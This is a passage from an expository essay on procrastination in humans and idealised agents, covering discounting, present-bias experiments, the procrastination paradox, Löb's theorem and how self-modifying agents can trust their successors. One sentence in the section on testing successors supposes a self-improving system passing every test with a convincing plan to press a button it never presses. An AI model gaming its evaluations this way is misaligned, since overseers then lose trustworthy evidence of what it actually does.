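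In the first step, the agent can collect a reward of 1/2 or wait and collect 2/3 in the next step, so it plans to wait. When the next step comes, its horizon has also moved forward one step, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because it always plans to collect the reward in the next step, it never earns anything.

The rewards are the same as the later ones in Hutter's example of the lazy immortal. The immortal fails because it has no best plan, whereas this agent fails because it has a best plan in every step but abandons it in the next. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 would stick to its original plan and collect 3/4 in the third step.

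Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that these programs rarely seem to have serious trouble with this, presumably because few games offer a prize that keeps growing while the player waits.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated agents with several kinds of discounting. In each of 200 steps, an agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required six moves in a row. An agent that always worked towards the large reward earned 33,000 in total.

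The researchers tried 11 versions of a hyperbolic discounter, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κt). The version with κ = 1.8, which they describe as "eternally procrastinating", planned at every step to take the 4 now and then make the six moves. It always took the 4 and never began the six moves, so it ended up with 792.

This was a demonstration of theory in a tiny artificial world, and the reported settings don't quite fit the result. With κ = 1.8, starting at once should be worth 100 to the agent, and taking the 4 first should be worth only 89. The program estimated these values from random samples, which may have led it to the wrong choice. The theory is sound, though. With κ = 10, starting at once is worth 19.6 and taking the 4 first is worth 20.4, so an agent that looks ten steps ahead and calculates exactly would postpone forever.

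Both programs knew exactly what rewards were available and when, so better information about the world wouldn't have helped them.

### How strong present bias is

Researchers can measure present bias by having people choose how much work to do on a later day, having them choose again when that day comes, and comparing the two choices. They usually use dull work rather than money because people can save or borrow money, so they don't have to spend it when they get it. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) found considerably more present bias for work than for money.

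In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 people chose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do, at various wages. They chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks for the same day than for any later date, which corresponds to a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. They also predicted their own choices, and these predictions suggested they understood only 9% to 18% of their present bias.

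*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter experiment in which 115 people typed strings of characters over three days. All payments came on the third day, so the researchers could separate the timing of the work from the timing of the money. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, but predicted a difference of only 10%. The researchers estimated β at 0.70 to 0.79 and the β participants expected of themselves at 0.80 to 0.88. On average, participants showed almost no present bias for money.

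The two experiments differ on how well people know themselves, but in both, people were at least partly naive. In the model, partial naivety is enough to cause endless delay. Someone with a β of 0.75 who expects it to be 0.84 would forever postpone a single task that costs four times its daily benefit. Measured in units of that daily benefit, waiting until tomorrow saves 1 and loses 0.75, so the person waits. They expect that waiting again tomorrow would save only 0.64 and lose 0.84, so they believe they will act then.

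However, typing for a few pence is very different from planning for retirement, and small changes in an experiment can alter the result. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days in advance or just before the work started. Workers showed far more present bias when the immediate consequence of their choice was certain.

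### Work with a distant deadline

Evidence of present bias in small tasks doesn't prove that the bias causes long delays, so some researchers have followed people through longer pieces of work. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, studied 84 psychology students who had to take part in seven hours of research during a 109-day semester. The students could choose when to do this and got nothing extra for finishing early. Some finished in the first month, and others did almost everything in the last two weeks.

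After the semester, the students chose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. Those who discounted the later amounts more steeply had also tended to do their research hours later. The correlation was 0.28, so discounting accounted for about 8% of the variation in when students did their hours. Discounting had no clear relationship with the day they finished or with how much they said they procrastinated.

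This is weak support for present bias. A student who discounts steeply but at a constant rate would also start late, as planned. The researchers would have needed to know a student's plan to show that the student had broken it. *Now or later* fitted a more detailed model to the same students' work and found that discounting, effort and the chance of success all mattered.

*Procrastination and Impatience* gives better evidence of inconsistency. It measured how quickly people completed an online game, a university application and a compulsory survey. Impatient people procrastinated more, but only on the game and the application, where delay had a downside. More than half of the participants who chose to be paid with a cheque at once, rather than a reasonably larger one two weeks later, were then slow to cash it.

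*The Dynamic Nature of Procrastination* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines how people decide each day whether to work now or later. Its 611 participants had a week to complete a long online reading task at their own pace. The researchers fitted two models to each person's progress. In one, people correctly calculate the value of working now, taking into account the best choices they could make later. The other, in which people estimate this value by imagining how their future work will go, fitted much better.

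People can be wrong when they imagine their future work, so they could make the same mistake as the naive agent. But the better fit doesn't show that they were too optimistic or that they gave extra weight to today.

Paying people on the same day as their effort, rather than later, also reduces procrastination less than present bias would suggest. *Effects of reward schedule and pressure on procrastination* (Zhang, Lin and Ma, 2022) reports an earlier reading experiment in which some participants were paid immediately and others later. Immediate payment reduced procrastination only among people who never finished the task. Those who finished procrastinated about equally under both arrangements.

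### Postponed pleasures

Present bias should make people enjoy things too early. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin show that naive people put off activities with immediate costs but rush into activities with immediate rewards. Yet people leave gift cards unused and never visit the sights in their own city.

*Procrastination of enjoyable experiences* (Shu and Gneezy, 2010) investigated this in five studies, whose results are summarized in CUBIC's *#80 Someday Never Comes*. Visitors who spent two weeks in a city saw more of its sights on average than people who had lived there for a year. People with a café gift certificate valid for two months were less likely to use it than people whose certificate was valid for three weeks. Free cinema tickets with later expiry dates also went unused more often.

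People who had longer to use something expected to be more likely to use it but were actually less likely to, according to a passage from the research quoted in Gift Shop Magazine (2009). Shu and Gneezy attribute this to people thinking they will have more free time later. Someone too busy for the café this week expects to be less busy next week, but then is just as busy.

Like the naive agent, the person waits because they wrongly expect to act soon. This mistake doesn't require present bias, but present bias may still play a part, since getting even a free coffee takes the small, immediate effort of going to the café.

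Some people instead wait for an occasion that is good enough. UCLA Anderson Review reports on a small pilot study of a graduate-school wine club by Shu and Marissa Sharif. Members usually paid $16 for a bottle and opened about two a week, but they kept special bottles, which cost $93 on average, for an average of two years. Golfers took a year to use a box of expensive balls, compared with four to six months for ordinary ones.

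Saving a special bottle of wine can be sensible, because drinking it on an ordinary Tuesday leaves none to open at a wedding. But real wine doesn't improve forever. Shu told Marketplace (2010) that she saves good wine herself, and that people who do this risk keeping it until it is undrinkable.

### Other reasons for delay

Someone who keeps putting off a task may have good reasons. For example, the task may take more effort on some days than on others, so it makes sense to wait for an easy day. Suppose a person with no present bias has four days to do a task. Each morning they learn how much effort it would take that day, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. On the last day they have to do it however much effort it takes, which will be 50 on average. So on the third day they should do it only if it takes less than 50. The same reasoning, applied backwards, gives a limit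 of 37.5 on the second day and about 30.5 on the first.

The chance that the person does the task on a given day, if it is still undone, rises from about 30% on the first day to 38%, 50% and finally 100%. To an observer, the person seems to be putting the task off until the deadline. Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that whenever the chance of completion never falls as the deadline approaches, some pattern of daily costs and benefits can explain the data, whatever the person's degree of present bias. A rush before a deadline is therefore not, by itself, evidence of present bias.

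Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking people in advance what they will do. Someone who is waiting for an easy day will predict correctly on average, though not on every day. A naive person will repeatedly do less than they predicted. The transcription experiments found this second pattern, so they are better evidence of present bias than any record of when people finish.

Optimistic predictions can have other causes, though. In *Motivated Procrastination* (2024), people had four weeks to complete a tedious task of unknown length. Those with more opportunity to believe what they wanted about the task became more optimistic about the work ahead and put off more of it, apparently because they remembered their experience of it selectively. They misjudged the task, not their own future preferences. Telling people exactly how much work is left should reduce this kind of delay,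 but it shouldn't help someone who knows the length and still prefers to start tomorrow.

Forgetting could also explain some of the unused gift certificates, since people have more time to forget one that lasts two months. A reminder halfway through would test this. If most people then used the certificate, they had probably forgotten it, but if they read the reminder and still didn't go, forgetting wasn't the main problem. Forgetting can't easily explain why residents see less of their city, because they pass many of the sights regularly.

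The beta-delta model can treat dislike of a task as a higher cost, as long as the person dislikes only the work. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that people may also fear what the work will reveal about them. A student who writes an essay the night before it is due can blame a bad mark on the lack of time. The paper's model reproduces some features of procrastination that discounting doesn't explain, such as why it often feels bad. Researchers could test the model on people by varying whether participants find out how well they did. This should matter a great deal to someone who fears looking incompetent, and very little to someone who would just rather do the work tomorrow.

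*Modulating task-outcome value to mitigate real-world procrastination via noninvasive brain stimulation* describes a clinical trial in which adults who procrastinated chronically had seven sessions of real or sham electrical brain stimulation. Those who had the real treatment procrastinated less in daily life, even six months later. Their improvement was associated with valuing the results of their tasks more, but not with disliking the tasks less. This fits an explanation based on discounting better than one based on aversion. But the researchers controlled only who got the stimulation, so the higher value may have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

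## When every later self is trusted to act

A person with present bias puts a task off because effort tomorrow seems smaller than effort today. An agent without this bias can also defer forever if it trusts its later selves too much.

Suppose an agent has to press a button once, and it doesn't matter when. At every step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons as follows:

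1. If the agent does nothing now, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that some later self will press it.
2. Whatever the next self proves is true.
3. Either way, a later self will press the button.
4. So doing nothing now is as good as pressing the button now.

The agent therefore does nothing. Every later self is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the *procrastination paradox*, after people who always plan to do some piece of work later.

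The owner of the wine that always improves and Hutter's lazy immortal agent both have a reason to wait, because they would get more by acting later. The agent with the button has a best plan and gains nothing by waiting, since pressing the button now gives it everything it wants. It goes wrong only because step 2 leads it to believe something false about its later selves.

### An agent that needs a proof

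An agent that can rewrite its own code needs something like step 2, even though the step may look like a careless assumption. Most theories of ideal agents take for granted that the agent's later versions will choose well. Fallenstein and Soares instead treat those versions as part of the world, so the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well, as it would with any other machine it built.

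Their agent has a *fallback*, an action it takes by default, and a *suggester*, a clever but unreliable program that proposes other actions. The suggester has to supply a formal proof that

expected value of the suggested action ≥ expected value of the fallback

If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback, which could be as safe as doing nothing. The suggester need not be reliable, because the agent checks every proof. Anyone who believes that the agent's theory proves only true statements can be sure that the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

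Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a new version that has a faster suggester and is otherwise the same. The agent would like to repeat the argument from the last paragraph. The new version will either take its fallback or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. To conclude that the new version will do well, the agent needs an axiom for every statement S:

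if the new version's theory proves S, then S is true

With this *trust axiom*, the agent can approve the new version if the new fallback is at least as good as the old one.

In the button problem, the fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1. The suggester proposes doing nothing. The next self will then either press the button or take an action that it has proved to be worth at least as much as pressing. By the trust axiom, doing nothing is also worth 1, so the agent accepts the suggestion.

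The agent could require a suggestion to be strictly better than the fallback. It would then press the button, because nothing is worth more than 1. But this requirement creates a new problem for a *Gödel machine*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better. According to Fallenstein and Soares, such a machine can't rule out that its present theory contains a contradiction. If the theory did, the machine could "prove" anything, and might by luck approve the best possible action. So the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present code.

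### Löb's theorem

If the old and new versions use the same theory, the trust axiom means that the theory includes the claim that whatever it proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that such a theory would prove every statement, including false ones. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states the theorem for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.

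The proof works for any theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. Let B be the statement "a later self will press the button", and suppose the theory proves "if B is provable, then B is true". In such a theory, it is possible to write a sentence L that refers to itself:

L: "If L is provable, then B is true."

The rest of the argument takes place inside the theory:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the theory proves "if L is provable, then B is true".
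2. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the theory also proves that L is provable.
3. From these two results, the theory proves B.
4. The theory vouches for B, so B is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if L is provable, then B is true. This is exactly what L states, so they amount to a proof of L.
6. L is therefore provable, and so B is true.

The argument uses no facts about the button or the agent, so it would work just as well if B were "0 = 1". A theory that implies all its own proofs are correct can therefore prove any statement. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent could prove that every possible action is at least as good as its fallback, and it would then approve any suggestion, however harmful.

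Self-reference of this kind can also lead agents to act. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate rather than waiting for each other forever. A proof that both will cooperate would make both cooperate, so the condition for Löb's theorem holds, and such a proof must exist. With the button, by contrast, a proof that a later self will press it stops the present self from doing so.

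### Too little trust

An agent can avoid the contradiction by doing without the trust axiom. If it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't prove that an equally strong successor will prove only true statements. It can't justify leaving the button to its next self, so it presses the button now. But it also can't justify replacing itself with a version that has a faster suggester. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the obstacle is also what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, so anyone who removes it has to be careful not to bring the paradox back.

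The obstacle can make an agent absurdly distrustful. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may act once it has established a certain statement, and that builds an assistant to look for a proof. The assistant, which uses the same theory as the machine, reports that it has found a proof, but the machine still can't conclude that the statement is true. It has to check every line itself, although it already knows what the result will be. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can never act.

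The problem also arises outside mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most common logics of knowledge and belief run into it once agents can think about self-referential sentences. In the standard logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, including the false ones. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

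### Chains of theories

Since an agent can't fully trust a successor that uses the same theory, it could give each successor a slightly weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. Each of these theories is consistent under a common mathematical assumption about very large infinite sets.

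An agent that starts with T₇ can leave the button to its successors at most seven times. The last successor uses T₀ and can't justify leaving the button to another agent of the same kind, so it presses the button. But the agent can also rewrite itself only seven times, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

Starting with a higher number would help. An agent that starts with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ can rewrite itself a million times. But in this model doing nothing also counts as a rewrite, because the agent replaces itself with an identical copy. At one decision per second, a million rewrites would run out in less than twelve days, and a billion in almost 32 years. The designers have to choose a number in advance, and the agent grows weaker with every step.

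An endless chain of theories would remove the limit. The numbers in such a chain go up instead of down, and each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed one in 2013. But in a short note the same year, Yudkowsky wrote up a theorem that every such chain proves false statements, at least if the theories extend Peano arithmetic and a computer can list them, as an agent would need to.

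The button example shows why. Suppose agent 1 uses T₁, agent 2 uses T₂, and so on, and each presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Agent 1 can prove that agent 2 will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will press it. Agent 1 trusts T₂, so it concludes that a later agent will press the button, and does nothing. Every other agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button, even though every theory proves that a later agent will.

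These theories aren't *sound*, because they prove something false, but they can still be *consistent*, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. This is possible because each theory can verify only that particular agents didn't press the button, which leaves open that some later agent will. The theories have only *nonstandard models*, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In these models, an agent does press the button, but at a step that comes after every ordinary step.

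Weaver tried to avoid the problem by replacing truth with *assertibility*, which means that a statement has a perfect justification. An agent using his system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't generally infer "S is true" from "S is assertible". He added the rule that an agent may do whatever S permits if it knows that S is assertible. The machine can then act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

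Letting a successor act for itself is harder. Weaver constructs an endless line of agents, each able to justify activating the next, but the first agent's permission depends on a number that must be larger than every ordinary number. He thinks the problem in its usual form probably has no standard solution. Activating another agent also counts as acting in this construction, so the permissions alone don't guarantee that any agent will finish the job.

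### Trusting only what can be checked

The mathematician Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found an endless chain of sound theories in December 2013 by asking for less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, numbers all possible proofs in ZFC. The theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom:

If proof number n is not a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

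An agent using T₅ can check that proof number 5 doesn't lead to a contradiction and conclude that T₆ is consistent. Its successor does the same with proof number 6, and so on without end. If ZFC is consistent, every agent in the line can do this. But Peano arithmetic can't prove in advance that all the checks will succeed, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent. This limit keeps the chain from collapsing into a theory that proves its own consistency.

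An agent can trust some of what its successor's theory proves just by knowing that the theory is consistent, even though consistency doesn't guarantee that everything the theory proves is true. Suppose T₆ proves that the agent will never destroy the world. If this were false, the agent would destroy the world at some step, say step 1,000. Calculating the first 1,000 steps would then disprove the statement, so T₆ would contradict itself. An agent using T₅ knows that T₆ is consistent, so it can conclude that the statement is true.

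This works for any statement that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. "A later self will press the button" isn't such a statement, because after any number of steps without a press, there could still be one later. An agent in this chain therefore can't rely on its successor's proof that the button will be pressed some day, so it presses the button now. It could rely on a proof that a later self will press the button within 1,000 steps, and since the theories are sound, a later self would do so.

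Each theory in the chain is still weaker than the one before it. T₅, for example, proves everything that T₆ proves and also that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ itself can't prove. But Fallenstein shows that, by one standard measure of strength, the theories stop getting weaker after some point, no matter how many successors an agent has.

### How discounting enters the proof

Many goals involve more than avoiding a disaster. Fallenstein and Soares therefore consider an agent that gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and wants the largest discounted total. To approve an action A over a fallback B, the agent needs a proof that A's total is at least as large as B's. That claim compares two infinite sums, so it doesn't seem that a finite calculation could refute it.

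With discounting, it is. The comparison is equivalent to the claim that for all numbers of steps m and n,

A's reward in the first m steps + the largest possible reward after step m ≥ B's reward in the first n steps

Each case takes only a finite calculation, if the rewards, weights and total weight are fractions that a computer can work out.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per step. An agent that got the largest reward at every step would have a total of 10, but only 0.018 of that would come after the first 60 steps. If A is worth 7.9 and B is worth 8, then after 60 steps A's total can't reach more than 7.918, even with the largest possible rewards from then on. B has collected at least 7.982 by then, so A can't catch up, and any claim that A is at least as good as B is false.

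An agent in Fallenstein's chain can therefore trust a successor's proofs about discounted rewards. This method fails without discounting. In the original button problem, a press is worth 1 at any step and never pressing is worth 0, so after a million steps without a press, the agent still can't tell whether it will get 1 or 0. If a press after t steps is worth 0.9^t instead, a very late press is worth almost the same as none.

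Discounting also breaks the tie between pressing now and later. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting a step is worth at most 0.9, so an agent with a consistent theory can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing now.

The drawback is that designers have to give the agent a preference about when it presses the button, even if they have none themselves. That preference can be weak, because the weights on rewards only need a finite sum. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its weight.

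### Probabilities and oracles

The paradox can also arise for agents that reason with probabilities, which matters because few real agents reason only by formal proof. Christiano and others developed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* recounts a week of failed versions before one looked as if it might work, and warns that the Löbian obstacle was not yet solved. Fallenstein later found that an agent using this logic can put off pressing the button in almost the same way as an agent that relies on proofs.

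The paradox also appears with *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines them exactly. Each question consists of a program and a number p. If the program always finishes, the oracle answers yes when the chance that the program outputs 1 is above p, and no when it is below p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

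According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), such an oracle lets programs predict their own behavior, which would normally lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. There is no contradiction if the oracle answers yes half of the time, because the program then outputs 1 half of the time.

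If a program never finishes, however, the oracle has more freedom. For example, a program might examine the agent's later selves one by one and output 1 as soon as it finds one that presses the button. If none of them does, the program runs forever, and the definition allows the oracle to treat the program's chance of outputting 1 as anything from 0 to 1. If each self asks whether this chance is above 0.99 and does nothing when the answer is yes, the oracle can answer yes every time without violating the definition, and no self ever presses the button.

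Discounting solves this version too. Suppose the program has a 10% chance of stopping and outputting 0 before it examines each self. This gives a press n steps away a weight of 0.9^n, the same as a discount factor of 0.9. The program now finishes with probability 1, so the oracle has to use the true chance that it outputs 1. That chance can't be more than 0.9, so the oracle answers no and the first self presses the button.

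*Heuristic estimators* are another possible alternative to proofs. These are hypothetical programs that would revise their estimates as they receive new arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that such a program might be able to trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. But at the time, nobody knew exactly how one would work. Work on probabilistic logic also shows that avoiding Löb's theorem isn't enough, because an agent might still leave the button to its later selves forever.

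### Does the paradox matter?

A common response is that the agent's argument has no *base case*, because each self relies on the next and none relies on an actual press. This is a good diagnosis, and it explains why the chain from T₇ down to T₀ works, since T₀ is a base case. But the agent can't solve the problem by rechecking its reasoning, because every step is valid if the trust axiom is true. Its designers have to change the axioms, for example by adding a count that falls with each successor.

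The trust axiom is unsafe even in a finite world, though others object that nothing real lasts forever. A finite world does prevent infinite deferral. If all the selves know that step 1,000 is the last, the final self has no successor and must press the button. The earlier selves may still wait, leaving the agent to finish at the last moment, as Schiavone and colleagues' cleaning robots did. But Löb's proof doesn't involve time, so an agent that will rewrite itself only once, in a world that ends tomorrow, can still prove that 0 = 1 if it fully trusts a successor with the same theory.

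Fallenstein and Soares's model includes a chance that the agent breaks down before the next step. If that chance is 1% and a broken agent never presses the button, waiting is worth at most 0.99, and an agent with a consistent theory presses the button now. Any chance of failure above zero would have the same effect.

This is a good reason to doubt that a real machine would get stuck in exactly this way, but it depends on the agent expecting a breakdown to be harmful. If the agent believes that a backup system would take over and press the button, waiting seems to lose nothing, as before. If the backup trusts its own successors in the same way, it may never press the button either. A risk of failure also can't repair an inconsistent theory, which would still prove that waiting is worth 1.

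The paradox is probably most useful as a test for proposed ways of trusting successors. It involves only one button and two actions, but it has exposed a flaw in several proposals that seemed promising.

### Testing successors instead

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit on approving successors. A *gate* is a program that must accept or reject every proposed update in a finite time. No gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else if updates can be arbitrary programs and their quality depends on what they do over unlimited time.

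The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well otherwise. So the gate either accepts a bad update or rejects a good one. Letting the gate decide partly at random doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

A gate can succeed if it checks a limited number of updates and evaluates only what they do within a time limit, because it can then run them all. But it may miss what happens later. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each improve the score within the time limit but make the agent's true performance worse. With a limit of 100 steps, a gate also couldn't distinguish a successor that presses the button at step 101 from one that never presses it.

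Current self-improving AI systems rely on tests of this kind. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the designers of these systems have given up the Gödel machine's proofs. One system, STOP, rewrites its own code and judges the changes by its scores on external benchmarks. A test that gives credit only for pressing the button would soon expose a system that always puts off pressing it. If the test also gives credit for a convincing plan to press the button later, the system could pass every time without pressing it.

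## Which kinds of discounting end the wait

Discounting gives the agent with the button a reason to press it now, but some kinds of discounting still let an agent wait forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, show the difference using the problem in which their agent that looked two steps ahead never acted. An agent can collect one reward at any time. If it waits t steps first, the reward is

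(t + 1)/(t + 2)

Like Hutter's lazy immortal, an agent that doesn't discount has no best time to act.

### The same choice under different discounts

*Geometric discounting* is exponential discounting in separate steps. With a discount factor of γ per step, acting after t steps is worth γ^t × (t + 1)/(t + 2). One more step of waiting raises the reward but multiplies its weight by γ, and it pays as long as

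(t + 1)(t + 3) < γ/(1 − γ)

The left side grows with every step while the right side stays the same, so the wait always ends. For γ = 0.9, the right side is 9. The left side is 3 at the start, 8 after one step and 15 after two, so the agent waits two steps and collects 3/4. With γ = 0.999, it waits 30 steps and collects 31/32. With any factor below 0.75, it acts immediately.

As γ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. It is roughly 1/√(1 − γ) steps, so an agent with γ = 0.99999 waits about 315 steps. A designer therefore can't avoid discounting by letting γ go to 1, because the agent would then never act. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that someone has to choose a factor below 1 in advance, and that it isn't clear how.

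If an agent has a fixed lifetime of 100 steps and counts every reward in that time equally, it acts in its last step and collects 100/101. A longer lifetime again delays the reward. Hutter describes a worker who earns l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row. With 110 days to live, the worker should work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000, and if it is immortal, it never takes the holiday.

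A moving horizon is worse, because an agent that gives equal weight to the next ten steps always plans to act in the last of them and so never acts, just like the agent that looked two steps ahead. Both agents keep waiting because they value a reward at the edge of their horizon as much as one today, not because the horizon is short. If the two-step agent gave the second step a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, it would act after two steps, just as a geometric discounter does.

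A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward s steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κs). In this problem it waits while (t + 1)(t + 3) is less than 1/κ. With κ = 0.001, it plans at the start to act after 31 steps but acts after 30. This inconsistency does almost no harm here, but Lamont and colleagues showed that hyperbolic discounters can procrastinate forever in other problems.

*Quadratic discounting* ties the weight of a reward to the agent's age when it arrives. A reward at age k gets a weight of

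1/(k(k + 1))

which is 1/2 at age 1, 1/6 at age 2 and 1/12 at age 3. A newborn agent acts at once, since one step of waiting raises the reward by a third but cuts its weight by two thirds. The weights fall more gently later in life. If the agent first meets the problem at age 1,000, it waits 21 steps.

The table compares these agents. The *effective horizon* is the number of steps until at most half of the total remaining weight is left.

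| Discounting | Acts after | Time-consistent? | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Yes, but it has no best plan here | Infinite |
| Fixed lifetime of 100 steps | 99 steps | Yes | Half of the remaining life, so it shrinks |
| Moving horizon of 10 steps | Never | No | 5 steps at every age |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 2 steps | Yes | 7 steps at every age |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 30 steps | Yes | 693 steps at every age |
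| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.001 | 30 steps | No | Infinite at every age |
| Quadratic, starting at age 1 | 0 steps | Yes | Equal to age, so it grows |
| Quadratic, starting at age 1,000 | 21 steps | Yes | Equal to age, so it grows |

An agent's time consistency doesn't determine whether it ever stops waiting. The agent that doesn't discount never acts, even though it is consistent, and the hyperbolic agent acts at a sensible time despite being inconsistent.

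### When later selves agree

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which kinds of discounting are time-consistent in every problem. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at age k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every age k, there is a positive number α such that

d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every step t from k onwards

So the agent's later weights must be a rescaled copy of its original weights for the same dates. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

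Any other change in the weights leads to a reversal in some problem. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 initially gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/3 and a reward three steps away a weight of 1/4, so the later date counts for 75% as much as the earlier one. When the earlier date arrives, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the later date counts for only 50% as much. If the agent can have 0.6 on the earlier date or 1 on the later one, it prefers at the start to wait for the 1, but two steps later it takes the 0.6. The proof applies the same method to any pair of dates whose relative weights have changed, setting the smaller reward between the old ratio and the new one.

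Suppose the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, as most models assume. Two dates that are one and two steps away now will be zero and one step away one step later, and consistency requires the ratio of their weights to stay the same. The same applies to neighboring dates at any distance, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before, which is geometric discounting. The economist Robert Strotz proved a version of this result in 1955.

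Every other consistent scheme ties the weights to dates or to the agent's age, as a fixed lifetime and quadratic discounting do. A designer who wants a more farsighted agent can't raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 halfway through its life, because that would change the ratios between the weights. Quadratic discounting makes the agent more patient with age while keeping those ratios fixed. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* suggests that people do something similar, since someone aged k seldom plans more than about k years ahead.

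An agent whose plans are only slightly inconsistent loses little reward. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss from changing plans, measured by the agent's first weights, is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next. For example, a program with γ = 0.9 might ignore rewards 60 or more steps ahead to save computing time. This makes it slightly inconsistent, but if rewards are between 0 and 1, it loses less than 0.02 over its whole life, out of a possible 10. For the moving horizon with equal weights, one full unit of weight changes at every step, so the bound is too large to be useful.

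An agent with a moving horizon can also stop waiting if it predicts its own behavior. Suppose the agent that looks two steps ahead expects to act in every even step. In step 2 it acts, because if it waited, it would also do nothing in step 3, which is as far as it looks. In step 1 it waits, because it knows it will act in step 2, and it ends up with 2/3. Acting in odd steps is just as stable, but then it gets only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter see this lack of a single answer as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

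### When a best plan exists

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives conditions that guarantee a best plan exists in any environment: the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations in each step, its rewards have fixed upper and lower limits, and the weights on all future rewards add up to a finite number.

If the total weight is finite, the weight after step m shrinks to zero as m grows. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, the rewards after step m add at most that remaining weight to a plan's value. Two plans that agree for long enough are therefore worth almost the same.

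This lets us construct the best plan one action at a time. We start with an infinite list of plans whose values approach the least upper bound. There are only finitely many first actions, so infinitely many plans on the list share one of them. We keep those plans and discard the rest, then do the same for the action after each possible observation, and so on. The shared actions form a complete plan that agrees with plans far down the list for as many steps as we like, so its value must equal the upper bound.

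Without discounting, the same construction produces the plan that never acts, as it does for Hutter's immortal agent. With γ = 0.9, acting after 100 steps is worth only about 0.00003, so never acting instead loses almost nothing. In Dubins and Savage's terms, discounting with bounded rewards makes every plan equalizing, so an agent that makes no mistake at any single step follows an optimal plan.

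Discount weights don't always need a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, but the agent in the waiting problem can collect only one reward, and the weight of that reward still falls to zero as the wait grows. If rewards arrived at every step, a hyperbolic discounter would assign infinite value to both one unit per step forever and half a unit per step forever, so it couldn't rank them by value.

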